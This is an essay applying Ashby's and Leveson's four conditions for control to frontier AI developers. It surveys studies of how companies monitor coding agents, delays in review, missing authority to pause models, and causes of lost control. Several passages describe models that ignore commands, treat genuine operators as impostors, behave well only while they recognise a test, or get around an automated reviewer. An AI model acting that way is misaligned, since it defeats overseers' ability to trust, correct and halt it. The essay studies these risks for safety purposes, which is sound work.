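# Ashby's four conditions for control, applied to the developers of frontier AI

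## The four conditions and where they come from

In engineering, control means keeping a process within limits despite disturbances. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, a pilot controls the attitude of an aircraft, and the managers of a chemical plant try to control what happens in it. Control theory studies these systems mathematically. Cybernetics, which emerged as a field in the 1940s and 1950s, looks for what they have in common across machines, animals and organisations. System safety, a branch of engineering that draws on both, treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not any part broke.

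A few companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Debate about whether they control these models tends to go in circles. Some people point to how little anybody understands about the inside of a large model, others to the fact that the company owns the computers and can turn them off, and both have a point. Nancy Leveson's system safety paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) argues that control over any system requires four conditions, and one can check a developer against each of them. The kind of shortfall matters too. Some gaps exist because nobody yet has the science, while others are gaps in monitoring, authority or speed, of a kind that railways and hospitals also have.

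Leveson, an aeronautics researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the conditions as four numbered sentences. In a later textbook she kept the sentences almost word for word and gave each a name:

- Goal condition: "The controller must have a goal or goals", for example to hold a value at a set point.
- Action condition: "The controller must be able to affect the state of the system".
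- Model condition: "The controller must be (or contain) a model of the system".
- Observability condition: "The controller must be able to ascertain the state of the system".

A controller is anything that acts to keep a process within limits. It can be a device, a program, a person, a team or a whole company. The process is called the controlled process (the "system" in these sentences). Its state is the set of facts about it at a given moment that, together with whatever happens to it afterwards, determine what it does next. The state of a moving train includes its position and speed, but not the colour of its carriages.

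Leveson built the four conditions into an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, the goals are safety constraints, which are limits on behaviour that must hold to avoid harm, such as the rule that a machine's power must never be on while its access door is open. Explaining an accident then means explaining why the controls did not enforce the constraint, which may or may not involve a broken part.

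### The loop and its delays

Together, the conditions describe a loop. A sensor measures something about the process and sends the reading to the controller. The controller updates its process model, compares it with the goal, and chooses a command using a procedure called the control algorithm. An actuator carries out the command, the process responds, the sensor measures the response, and the loop repeats. Throughout, disturbances arrive from outside. In a heated room, the thermometer is the sensor, the boiler is the actuator, and someone opening a window is a disturbance.

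No controller does better than its measurements allow, and it is easy to measure the wrong thing. Leveson describes an old mechanical gauge in the cab of a train. The driver could tell from its flickering needle that the engine's valves were opening and closing, and also that the gauge was still connected and the needle free to move. Electrical controls later let operators work from a distance, so designers had to decide in advance which facts an operator would need, and they sometimes chose badly. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators saw a signal that power had reached a valve and wrongly took it to mean that the valve had moved.

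Many control loops have an automatic controller and a person who supervises it. The supervisor needs models of both the process and the automation. In 1995, the pilots of an American Airlines flight to Cali, Colombia, lacked the model of the automation. They wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, labelled R on the approach chart. In the flight computer, R stood for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. When one of the pilots typed R, the aircraft turned towards the mountains.

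Commands also take time to have an effect, and Leveson distinguishes three delays. Dead time is how long an actuator takes to start responding to a command. Time constants describe how slowly the process changes once the actuator has moved. For example, a cold room warms gradually even if the boiler fires immediately. Feedback delays arise because sensors take readings only at intervals. The loop delay is the total time between a change in the process and a correction taking effect.

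A hypothetical example shows why delay matters. Suppose the water in a tank is rising by 2 centimetres a minute. An operator reads the gauge every five minutes, the valve takes one minute to start closing, and the flow takes another two minutes to stop. If the water passes the operator's warning mark just after a reading, it rises another 12 to 16 centimetres before it stops. If the mark is 10 centimetres below the brim, the tank overflows even though the operator has a goal, a valve, a gauge and a good understanding of tanks.

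Delay can also turn a correction into a new disturbance. A ship responds slowly to its rudder, so a helmsman who keeps turning the wheel until the bow moves will have turned it too far. One remedy is to act early on a prediction, which requires a better process model. Leveson mentions another remedy for organisations, where a new standard may take years to write. They can give the decision to people lower in the hierarchy, who get their information sooner.

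### Two accidents and the word "a"

The Mars Polar Lander was a NASA spacecraft that had to keep its descent engines running until it reached the surface. On the way down, its software mistook noise from a Hall effect sensor (a device that responds to magnetic fields) for the sign of a landing and shut the engines off. The actuators did what the software commanded, and the goal was sound, since a lander on the ground should turn its engines off. The process model was wrong about one fact of the present state, whether the lander had reached the surface.

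The *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry, capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The constraint was that the car-deck doors had to be closed before the ship left port. The captain could have enforced it by keeping the ship at its mooring, and he presumably knew the danger of sailing with the doors open. But he thought they were shut and gave the order to leave.

Taken literally, the model condition was met by these controllers. The lander's software contained a model of the descent, and the captain had one in his head. Leveson requires "a model", which can be inaccurate. In her account of what a process model must contain, she lists the required relationships among the variables, their current values, and the ways the process can change, but she doesn't require these contents to be correct.

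Leveson introduces the demand for accuracy after setting out what control requires, when she explains why control fails. To choose effective commands, a controller has to know the current state of the process and estimate what each possible command would do to it. Accidents happen when the controller's model doesn't match the process. In her later textbook, Leveson sensibly says that no model is complete in an absolute sense, and that the aim is a model complete enough that nobody who relies on it violates a safety constraint. How much the model must include therefore depends on the goal. A thermostat needs one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a great many.

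It is better to keep the condition in its weak form and treat accuracy separately, because a process model can be wrong in two ways. It may be wrong about the current state, as on the ferry. Doors are easy to understand, so a reliable report from the car deck would have corrected the captain's model. It may also be wrong about how the process works. Leveson gives the example of high-pressure steam engines in the first half of the nineteenth century. Engineers quickly learned a lot about thermodynamics and how steam acts in the cylinder, but they knew little about how pressure builds up in a boiler, how corrosion affects it, or why boilers explode. They added safety devices, which failed because the designers did not fully understand what went on inside the boiler. Closer monitoring alone would not have given them that understanding. Accident rates fell only well after the middle of the century,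 once engineers understood how boilers generate steam.

So a rough test for any shortfall in an AI developer's control is whether it looks more like the ferry or the boiler.

### What Ashby supplied

Leveson credits the four conditions to Ashby (1956), *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, and her later textbook cites the same book. W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House in Gloucester. He wrote the book for biologists, psychologists and sociologists who had only elementary mathematics. Chapters 10 and 11, where he works out what regulation and control are, contain the elements of the four conditions in a different arrangement, but not the list itself.

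*An Introduction to Cybernetics* starts from what Ashby calls essential variables and a set of acceptable values for them. In a thermostatic water bath, the essential variable is the temperature, and the acceptable set might run from 36 to 37 °C. Disturbances such as draughts and cold objects threaten to push the temperature out of that range, and a regulator counteracts them. The goal comes from outside the theory. Ashby writes that before anybody can regulate anything, or even discuss regulating it, they must know what is important and what is wanted. The theory can't determine, for example, that a cat has to keep itself dry and a fish has to keep itself wet.

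He then strips regulation down to a game between two players, D for the disturbance and R for the regulator. Both can see this table:

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

D picks a row. R sees the row, then picks a column, and wins if the letter where the two cross is *a*. R can always win by answering row 1 with column β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ.

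All of Leveson's conditions are present in the game. R wants an *a*, can choose a column, has the table, and sees D's move. Ashby does not remove these conditions one at a time, but his table makes it easy to do so. Without the goal, no outcome counts as a win. If D picks rows at random, losing any one of the other three conditions leaves R winning one game in three. When R can't see the row, or sees it but has only one column to play, this is because each column holds exactly one *a*. When R sees the row and can play any column but doesn't have the table, R must guess, and each row holds only one *a*. Over many games R could work out the table from the results, and a controller can often learn its process model in the same way.

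The fit with Leveson's list is close but not exact. In Ashby's game the regulator observes the disturbance, while Leveson's controller observes the process and learns of a disturbance through its effects. The error-controlled regulator in Ashby's next chapter is closer to her loop. Ashby also divides the role of Leveson's controller between a controller, which chooses the target, and a regulator, which must obey and bring it about. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome. This division is relevant to companies, where the people who set a limit are often not the people who enforce it.

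In the game, the table stands for the hard facts of the world, which the regulator has to take for granted, and R's winning strategy fits those facts. This falls short of the model condition, which says that every controller must be or contain a model. Ashby's earlier chapter on black boxes, systems whose insides are partly closed to direct observation, covers machines that share a structure, exactly or in simplified form, and includes a section on the "incompletely observable Box". For the model condition, Leveson also cites a 1970 paper by Conant and Ashby, the source of what cyberneticians call the good regulator theorem, so Ashby's 1956 book was evidently not the whole basis for the list. It seems fairest to credit Ashby with the ideas and Leveson with the list, since she condensed his work into four sentences and most likely chose those four, in that form, herself.

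### Necessary conditions, and what they leave out

Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), two researchers who write about nuclear power, give nearly the same list in *Safety management*. Their four necessary conditions for successful control are a system model, observability, controllability and a preference relation. Controllability corresponds to Leveson's action condition, and the preference relation, which separates desired outcomes from undesired ones, corresponds to her goal condition.

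Two of the changes have some substance. Wahlström and Rollenhagen require a model that a controller can use to predict, with certainty or in probabilities, what selected actions would bring about, which moves part of the demand for accuracy into the condition itself. Their preference relation can also express more than a set point can, such as a trade-off between the cost of intervening and the time a process spends outside its limits, and it applies to the process's whole path as well as its end state. They divide the possible states into a safe region, an unsafe region and a region whose safety is unsettled. For a new technology, the third may be the largest.

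The four conditions are necessary in the sense that, without all of them, nobody can count on a process staying within its limits. It may still do so with no controller at all, as an unheated room may happen to be warm. There are two apparent exceptions. One is open-loop control, in which the controller works from prepared responses and takes no direct feedback from the state of the process. Wahlström and Rollenhagen report that the nuclear industry handled emergencies this way before the accident at Three Mile Island, on the reasoning that a response worked out in advance is likely to be better than one improvised under pressure. But somebody must have foreseen the situation and prepared a response to it. In effect, the observing was done earlier, and it covers only the situations people thought of.

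The other exception comes from Ashby, who contrasts a tortoise with a fencer. The fencer has no armour and survives by watching his opponent closely, while the tortoise's shell reduces many kinds of blows to almost nothing without any information about them. A passive barrier like the shell protects without a process model or a sensor. But its protection is limited by its thickness, and checking whether it will hold against a new attacker, or whether it has cracked, requires observation. The four conditions are therefore best read as conditions for active control, with passive barriers as a partial substitute.

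Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee safety. Wahlström and Rollenhagen think it is impossible to give sufficient conditions for the safety of a whole system, because one can always argue that some unknown sequence of events would lead to an accident. They think it may be possible for restricted parts of a system.

The conditions also leave out the control algorithm, the rule for turning readings into commands, so a controller may meet all four and still choose badly. Leveson recounts an accident at a chemical reactor in England. Its designers had told the programmers that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every setting as it was. One day, just after catalyst was added to the reactor, the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at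 a trickle. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the atmosphere through the relief valve. Every component, including the software, had worked as specified. One could attribute the accident to the goal, since nobody had written into the software the constraint that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst does, but one could equally attribute it to the control algorithm.

A correct command may also come too late, as with the tank, stop too soon, or go to an actuator that does not respond. When two controllers share a process, each may act reasonably on its own and still produce a bad result together. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after the automatic collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller gave conflicting advice. One crew followed the system and the other followed the controller. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews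 had followed the same source.

Finally, each condition can be partly met. In Ashby's game, an R who can tell only whether D played 1 or something else will always win on row 1 and can win on one of the other two rows, so R wins two games in three. An R with two columns instead of three also wins two in three. With no information about D's move, or with only one column, R would win one in three.

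The degree to which the conditions are met is harder to quantify when the process is an organisation. Wahlström and Rollenhagen apply their conditions to a small group that studies incidents and recommends changes to a plant, and ask whether auditors and senior managers control that group. The auditors have a very simple model of how the group performs, and their observations are crude. Managers see more, including the quality of the reports and the resources the group has used, but may also need surveys and interviews. Observability is "very doubtful" to begin with, and a simpler model would help. Controllability looks secure if the group exists only to produce reports, but the reports achieve nothing if managers file them and do not act. The preference relation is difficult because both the number and the quality of the reports count. The check is informative because it locates the weak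 points, though it does not give a pass or fail. We should expect much the same from a check on an AI company.

### Observability and controllability as mathematics

Control theorists use "observable" and "controllable" as exact terms, each with a yes-or-no test, but Leveson's sentences do not use them in this sense. The smallest useful example for these tests is a cart that rolls along a straight track without friction. Its state has two variables, position and velocity. At each clock tick, the position increases by the velocity, and the velocity stays the same. In matrix form, with a semicolon between rows, this rule is A = (1, 1; 0, 1).

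A sensor corresponds to a row C that picks out what it measures, so C = (1, 0) for a position sensor and C = (0, 1) for a velocity sensor. The first reading is C times the starting state, and the second is CA times the starting state. The process is observable if the sensor's readings determine the starting state. With two state variables, this happens exactly when the matrix made by placing C on top of CA has rank 2, meaning that neither row is a multiple of the other. Later readings add no further information about the starting state.

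A column B shows which variable an input pushes. It is (0; 1) for a push on velocity and (1; 0) for a push on position. The process is controllable if some sequence of pushes takes it from any state to any other. With two variables, this is possible exactly when the matrix formed by placing B beside AB has rank 2.

| Sensor or input | Matrix to test | Rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position sensor, C = (1, 0) | (1, 0; 1, 1) | 2 | Reveals position and velocity |
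| Velocity sensor, C = (0, 1) | (0, 1; 0, 1) | 1 | Never reveals position |
| Input to velocity, B = (0; 1) | (0, 1; 1, 1) | 2 | Steers position and velocity |
| Input to position, B = (1; 0) | (1, 1; 0, 0) | 1 | Cannot change velocity |

The results are easy to check by hand. If a position sensor reads 3 and then 5, we can infer that the velocity is 2 without measuring it. Wahlström and Rollenhagen make this distinction in words, saying that measuring a variable requires more than observing it, and that a controller who can only observe has to collect outputs over time and estimate. If the only sensor measures velocity and always reads 2, a cart that started at 0 and a cart that started at 100 produce identical records, so neither more observation nor more computing power can tell them apart.

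As an example of action, suppose a cart at rest at position 0 should come to rest at 10. A push that adds 10 to its velocity brings it to 10 one tick later, and a push of −10 stops it there. An input that changes only position can put the cart anywhere but never changes its velocity, so it can't stop a moving cart.

The tests are in some ways less demanding than Leveson's conditions. They don't account for measurement error. If each position reading can be off by 1, a velocity calculated from two successive readings can be off by as much as 2, and the controller has to compare readings ten ticks apart to reduce the error to 0.2. They also don't account for the strength of the controller's pushes. If each push is limited to 1 unit in either direction, the trip from 0 to 10 takes seven ticks instead of two, yet the rank is still 2. Finally, they describe the process and its sensors, whether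 or not anybody reads them. Anyone standing beside the doors of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* could see whether they were open, but the controller was on the bridge, and Leveson's condition requires that the controller be able to ascertain the state.

In other ways the tests are too strict. Suppose the only goal is to keep the cart below a certain speed. The controller then needs only a velocity sensor, even though the process fails the observability test. Or suppose the only goal is to keep the cart near one spot, and the controller knows the cart's velocity. An input to position is then enough, even though the process fails the controllability test, because the controller can move the cart back by the right amount at every tick. The goal determines which parts of the state a controller must be able to observe and change. A developer may therefore observe enough for some purposes even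 if it can't read most of what goes on inside a model, and the argument has to be about which purposes those are.

The tests also take A as given. Two position readings give a velocity only if you already know that the cart rolls freely. If there is friction, or if somebody pushes the cart between readings, the same subtraction gives a wrong answer with no sign of the error. Wahlström and Rollenhagen say that observability and controllability always belong to a specific model of a system. Anybody can write down the state variables for a cart and the rule that connects them, but nobody could do this for a boiler in 1830. "Ascertain the state" was then a harder demand than it looks, because it was not clear which facts made up the state.

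## Who controls what inside a frontier developer

With the cart, it was obvious what the process was and who controlled it, but this is harder to establish for a frontier developer. Suppose that at two in the morning an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line) deletes a folder it should have left alone. The engineer who started the task is asleep, and a program that checks each command allowed the deletion. The safety team reads a summary after the session ends, managers hear about the deletion at their next meeting, and a regulator may get a report up to 15 days later, if the event counts as an incident. All of these are controllers, and each gets different information at a different time. We therefore have to specify which controller and which process we mean before we can say whether "the developer" could ascertain the state of the process.

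### Three loops

*Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) describes organisations as nested control loops, each with its own limits on what it can observe and change. The outer loops run more slowly and work mostly by setting goals and options for the inner loops. Leveson's textbook, *Engineering a Safer World*, describes a similar hierarchy and divides it into one structure for developing a system and another for operating it. An aircraft manufacturer may directly control only development, so it has to tell airlines what its safety analysis assumed, and the airlines have to report how the aircraft perform.

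A frontier developer has at least three such loops:

| | Training | Supervision of agents | Oversight of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Researchers | Engineers, safety staff, monitoring software | Managers, boards, governments |
| Controlled process | A model in training | Agents at work | The company and its staff |
| Sensors | Training scores, evaluations, probes of the model's insides | Session logs, automated alerts, code review | Risk reports, incident reports, audits, whistleblowers |
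| Actuators | Data, rewards, settings, stopping the run | Blocked commands, permissions, termination | Approvals, budgets, laws, penalties |
| Typical time scale | Minutes for a score, days to months for a correction | Instant for a blocked command, half an hour or more for a review | Days for an incident report, months or years for a new rule |

In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to improve its score on some task. Researchers choose the data and the scoring, and they can stop a run or go back to a saved version. The scores arrive quickly, but researchers can learn little from them about how the model will behave in a new situation. For that, they have to run evaluations or examine the model's internals, and changing what they find may take much more training.

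Supervision starts once the model is at work. The logs can include its commands, their results and its chain of thought, which is its written intermediate reasoning. Some of the actuators work automatically, such as a sandbox, which is a restricted environment that limits what an agent can reach. Others, such as rejecting an agent's code, require a person to act.

The people in the outermost loop mostly depend on reports that others write. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. But a report does not guarantee a response. Flach and colleagues recount how cost-cutting at the Millstone nuclear power station, which began in the 1980s, led to growing complaints from workers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission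 was receiving about 50 allegations a year from employees, but it became more active only in early 1996, partly because *Time* magazine was preparing a story.

Sometimes one loop has the sensor and another has the actuator. In a study of 36 fast-food restaurants, 25 used an enzyme-based floor cleaner that works only in cold water, and 62 per cent of the employees who used it mopped with warm or hot water. A single restaurant has few slips, and each is easy to blame on carelessness. Researchers could see the pattern because they pooled data from many restaurants, but only local managers could change how people mopped. Similarly, an engineer may dismiss an agent's odd behaviour as a one-off when a colleague with access to thousands of sessions would recognise it.

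### A developer reconstructed from public documents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examine the second loop and the part of the third inside the company, for a developer whose own agents write its code. They say such a developer has lost control when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm, so a correct command that arrives too late counts as lost control.

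Developers do not publish a full plan of how they supervise their agents, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic company. They based it on the safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards (documents that describe a model and its tests) of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on laws already in force. No real company necessarily has this exact set of controls. In the plan, an automated monitor reads agent sessions, a second program filters and summarises its alerts, and a small team checks some tens of cases a week. People review the agents' code before it enters the shared codebase and approve commands that are not on a permitted list. At least some of the agents work in sandboxes. Carlucci and colleagues ask whether serious hazards remain with all of these controls in place.

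It applies three methods from system safety:

- STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) treats the documents as the early design of a control system and looks for incomplete loops, unassigned responsibilities and poor coordination.
- STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which is based on STAMP, takes each control action and asks how it could cause harm if a controller omits it, takes it when it is not needed, mistimes it, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time.
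- FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) assumes that every control works as designed and asks how ordinary variation in people's work could still add up to a bad result.

The STECA model contains 15 controllers: five AI programs, four pieces of infrastructure and six human roles. Its control structure is a table with 21 rows. Each row records which controller acts, which process the action affects, and how the controller learns about that process. When the documents didn't cover a point of governance, the researchers wrote "absent" instead of guessing.

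They found about 50 gaps. Near the agents, where the documents are detailed, most gaps are doubts about whether a control is strong enough, such as whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. Higher up, whole parts are missing. Four control actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on what a model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries
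- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting incidents to the regulator

The documents also don't identify who writes or updates the policies enforced by four controls they do describe: access control, the list of permitted commands, the automated security tests and the sandboxes. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they could approve a hundred reasonable exceptions without noticing that a policy had become much looser.

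The table also has five rows with no stated feedback. Two of them belong to the executive safety officer, who decides how far to scale up models and can allow a model into temporary internal use before its audit is complete. The public documents state what this officer may decide, but not what information the officer receives.

Carlucci and colleagues put more emphasis on another feature of this role. They found a named authority who can widen deployment but nobody named who can narrow it. However, in their own table, the safety officer can also "restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The gap is clearer for a model already in use, because pausing or restricting such a model is one of the four actions without a named executor. The asymmetry therefore seems to be mainly about reversing a decision after somebody has made it.

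### Late commands and weakening controls

In the composite company, human reviewers look at a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. This figure comes from OpenAI's description of how it monitors its internal coding agents. Carlucci and colleagues list it among their sources only as a review latency, so at OpenAI it may be the automated monitor's delay rather than a human reviewer's.

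When the half hour starts matters more than its length. Some agents work for hours or even a whole day. If the whole run counts as one interaction, a hypothetical agent that issues a command every ten seconds for eight hours will have issued 2,880 commands before the half hour begins. Its code may also be in the shared codebase by then, because the monitor works separately from code review and its risk score can arrive after reviewers have accepted the change.

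One of the unsafe control actions in the STPA analysis is the safety team shutting an agent down after it has already done something harmful. This can happen even when nothing breaks and nobody misunderstands the model, because an alert sat in a queue or because the team saw the problem and then had to wait for the company's decision procedure. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that if agents outpace their overseers, the company should slow the agents down or hold back their output until the overseers catch up. The permitted list and the classifiers that examine single actions avoid this delay because they work before a command runs, but they stop only what somebody thought to prohibit or trained a classifier to recognise.

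FRAM revealed four more problems. In the first, many controls gradually weaken together. Engineers accumulate exceptions, the safety team drops alerts that never lead to a finding, and the number of reviewers stays the same while the agents produce more code. Each change makes sense, but they all respond to the same pressures, so the backups weaken at the same time as the controls they back up.

Even when the training and monitoring loops both work as intended, a gap can open suddenly between them when the company switches to a new model. The new model has different habits and abilities, while the monitors are still tuned to the old one.

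In the other two patterns, the agent influences the people and tools that check it. Its code becomes part of the codebase, which later agents read and reviewers use to judge what normal code looks like. If the agent has a systematic bias, that bias can get into the tests that should catch it. The agent also explains each change it proposes. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it, and may never ask whether the change was a good idea. More review time would not necessarily help, because even a careful reviewer starts from the agent's explanation.

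Carlucci and colleagues show that an outsider can't check whether any of this is happening at a particular company. They don't claim that it is, and a developer may have assigned every one of these duties without publishing the fact. They also acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure, and that language models helped generate the lists of hazards. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but they had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it can't cover an agent that deliberately evades them.

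These findings all fit the ferry rather than the boiler, since they concern who has authority, who sees what, and how soon. That is partly because the methods examine the organisation around the model and treat the model as one component. A study like this can show that ordinary gaps are plausible, but not that the gaps in understanding the model are any smaller.

A company could easily remove some of the uncertainty. Naming the person who may withdraw a model from internal use would reveal no secrets. The company could share more sensitive figures, such as the time from an alert to an intervention or the number of exceptions to the sandbox rules, in full with an auditor under confidentiality and publish only the totals. Carlucci and colleagues recommend this arrangement, which would give the outer loop a better sensor than a description of policy.

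### Sorting the causes of lost control

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, include the model itself, and they use STAMP to sort the ways in which people might lose control of a system that contains AI. The two studies share an author, Sean Fillingham, so they are not fully independent. Barrett and colleagues take one simple loop, in which people operate a process with an AI model inside it, and ask what could go wrong in each part:

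- The control algorithm: safety constraints may be missing, out of date or dropped too soon. People may also know that they should take a system offline and refuse, because revenue or an essential service depends on it.
- The process model: people may be wrong about the model's goals or its abilities, or may not notice that its working environment has changed.
- The controlled process: the model may receive a command and not comply, either because it pursues other goals or because it judges that the command would cause harm.
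- Sensors and actuators: feedback may be missing, late or wrong, and a model might even reject a genuine command by treating the person who sent it as an impostor.

They wanted to give safety engineers a list of prompts. They tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses agents to search chats for bomb threats, and many of the generic entries applied. This suggests that engineers can use the list, but it can't show how complete the list is or which causes are common, because the entries come from reasoning rather than accident counts.

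Sorting the failures still helps with the central question, because their causes differ in kind. A company that won't switch off a profitable system has a problem of authority and incentives, which no discovery about neural networks would fix. A company whose staff are working from an outdated list of a model's abilities needs better records. But if researchers reward a model for one thing and it learns to pursue something else that looks the same in every test, better records won't help, because the missing fact isn't in any record. Barrett and colleagues put the last two cases under the process model, so knowing which part of the loop failed doesn't tell us whether the cause was ignorance or neglect.

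Their loop covers only operation, leaving out training, the layers of management and regulation above the controller, and interactions among several agents. They compare AI with organisations, where a chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more than any one person. The comparison suggests that a controller need not be cleverer than what it controls. But they point out that AI may differ from a workforce in its speed and in the scale on which it could deceive, and those differences affect the things supervision depends on.

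### Whether a developer needs control over its models

All of this assumes that a developer needs control over its models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway. A farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook still goes hungry, and so lacks control over being fed. The definition concerns getting the outcome you want, and does not require control over the AI itself.

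In practice, Chin and colleagues' account keeps most of what Leveson asks for. A controller needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs to be able to set and change its goals, keep them from conflicting, and have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The account differs from Leveson's in what the controller has to control. A company that wants no agent ever to alter its payroll can put payroll on a network that agents can't reach. It then needs to understand the network but hardly anything about the agents. If it wants an agent to run the payroll without making harmful changes, it can't isolate payroll this way and has to control the agent's conduct. Chin and colleagues are therefore right that control over a model is only a means, but it is hard to do without for a company that gives its agents real access.

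Chin and colleagues also insist that control depends on who holds it and at what level. A developer could meet all its own targets while a court, in one of their examples, struggles with a flood of AI-generated evidence. The court loses control although no AI gains it. But Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as reliable, so a company could stay "in control" simply by setting itself easy goals. Carlucci and colleagues face a similar problem because they define losses from the developer's point of view, listing lost revenue and a damaged reputation alongside lost control of the codebase. A claim that a developer is in control is therefore hard to assess without knowing whose goals it refers to.

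A more direct objection is that a model which is safe by design would need no continuous control. Engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to monitoring it. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) counts eliminating hazards among the most effective approaches to safety, although its examples of good design also include monitoring and designing for controllability. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson describes a high-power outlet behind a door, with the circuit wired through the door so that opening it cuts the power. An active version would need a sensor to detect the open door and a controller to send a command, and either could fail. If someone could build a model that was harmless in the same way as the outlet, most of the second loop would be unnecessary.

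It is hard to verify that a model is safe by design. An electrical outlet is easier to check because you can see where the wire runs and you know what a broken circuit does. To show that a model is safe, developers have to say what counts as harm, predict how a design will behave, test it, and change it if it fails. These are Ashby's four conditions applied to training. Barrett and colleagues describe how developers could believe their tests had verified a model's goals when the model had recognised the tests and behaved well only while they lasted. If the developers have also removed the monitoring because they consider the model "safe by design", nobody will be watching when its behaviour changes.

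Safety also depends on the surroundings. In Leveson's example, firing a gun may be perfectly safe in an empty desert but not in a crowded shopping mall. Similarly, a model that finds flaws in software might be useful to a company repairing its own code and dangerous in the hands of a thief. A proof of safety would therefore have to cover the settings in which people will use the model, or somebody would have to supervise its use to keep it within the settings the proof covers.

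This reply doesn't rule out safety by design. If developers had a proof that a model was safe in every realistic setting, constant supervision would add little, and they would need to control the model mainly while building it. Without such a proof, calling a model safe by design is a prediction about its behaviour, and developers still need a way to find out if it is wrong. Barrett and colleagues point out that modelling the control structure could also show that no effective structure exists for the proposed system, in which case nobody should build it.

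## The goal condition and what developers aim for

A controller needs something to compare its readings with. Leveson's condition requires only "a goal", and a company that wants to "be safe" has one, but nobody could run a control loop on it. A thermostat set to 20 °C has a variable it can measure, a limit, and a rule for what to do when the reading falls below it. "Be safe" specifies no variable, so no reading could show that the company had failed, and it gives no rule for what to do if it had.

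A usable goal can be more abstract than a temperature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites figures from two older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers can't read these probabilities off an instrument. One aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours, so they calculate the figure from what they know about the parts and how they fail together. Only somebody with a good process model can therefore use a goal of this kind.

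Frontier developers mostly publish other kinds of goals: documents on how a model should behave, and capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to add safeguards or stop.

### Documents on how a model should behave

OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness to intent, which means models should understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, not just follow instructions literally. Anthropic has a similar document, which it calls a constitution.

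These documents serve as goals for the training loop. As Ziosi and colleagues describe, such specifications guide the technical teams and data labellers when they train and evaluate a model. A labeller can compare two answers and pick the more honest one, so the trainers learn which way to push the model, but not how much dishonesty is too much. Intent is also hard to judge. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes the old drafts, one labeller may think it served the user faithfully and another may think it did harm.

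OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec and that it was exploring new training methods. People were already using those models, so OpenAI evidently doesn't withdraw a model just because it falls short of the document.

A developer can turn part of a value into something it can count. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which an automated reviewer refuses to let a model do something. The model fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weak configuration to get around the reviewer, but not if it stops or looks for a safer alternative. OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, never tried to get around the reviewer. This goal has a variable and a limit, but it covers only one of the thousands of situations in which a model might be unfaithful to somebody's intent.

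### Thresholds and whether two assessors would agree

Capability thresholds are more like set points, because the company promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, says that it published the first in September 2023 and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

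Ability is a stand-in for risk here. Ziosi and colleagues object that it mainly shows whether a harm is possible and often leaves out the circumstances that affect how likely the harm is, such as what attackers are currently doing. But a developer can test for ability before anybody gets hurt.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels and turn them into working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

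For each of its automated evaluations, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest a model may have crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, considers the score along with other evidence and makes a recommendation based on what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". The company's leadership then decides.

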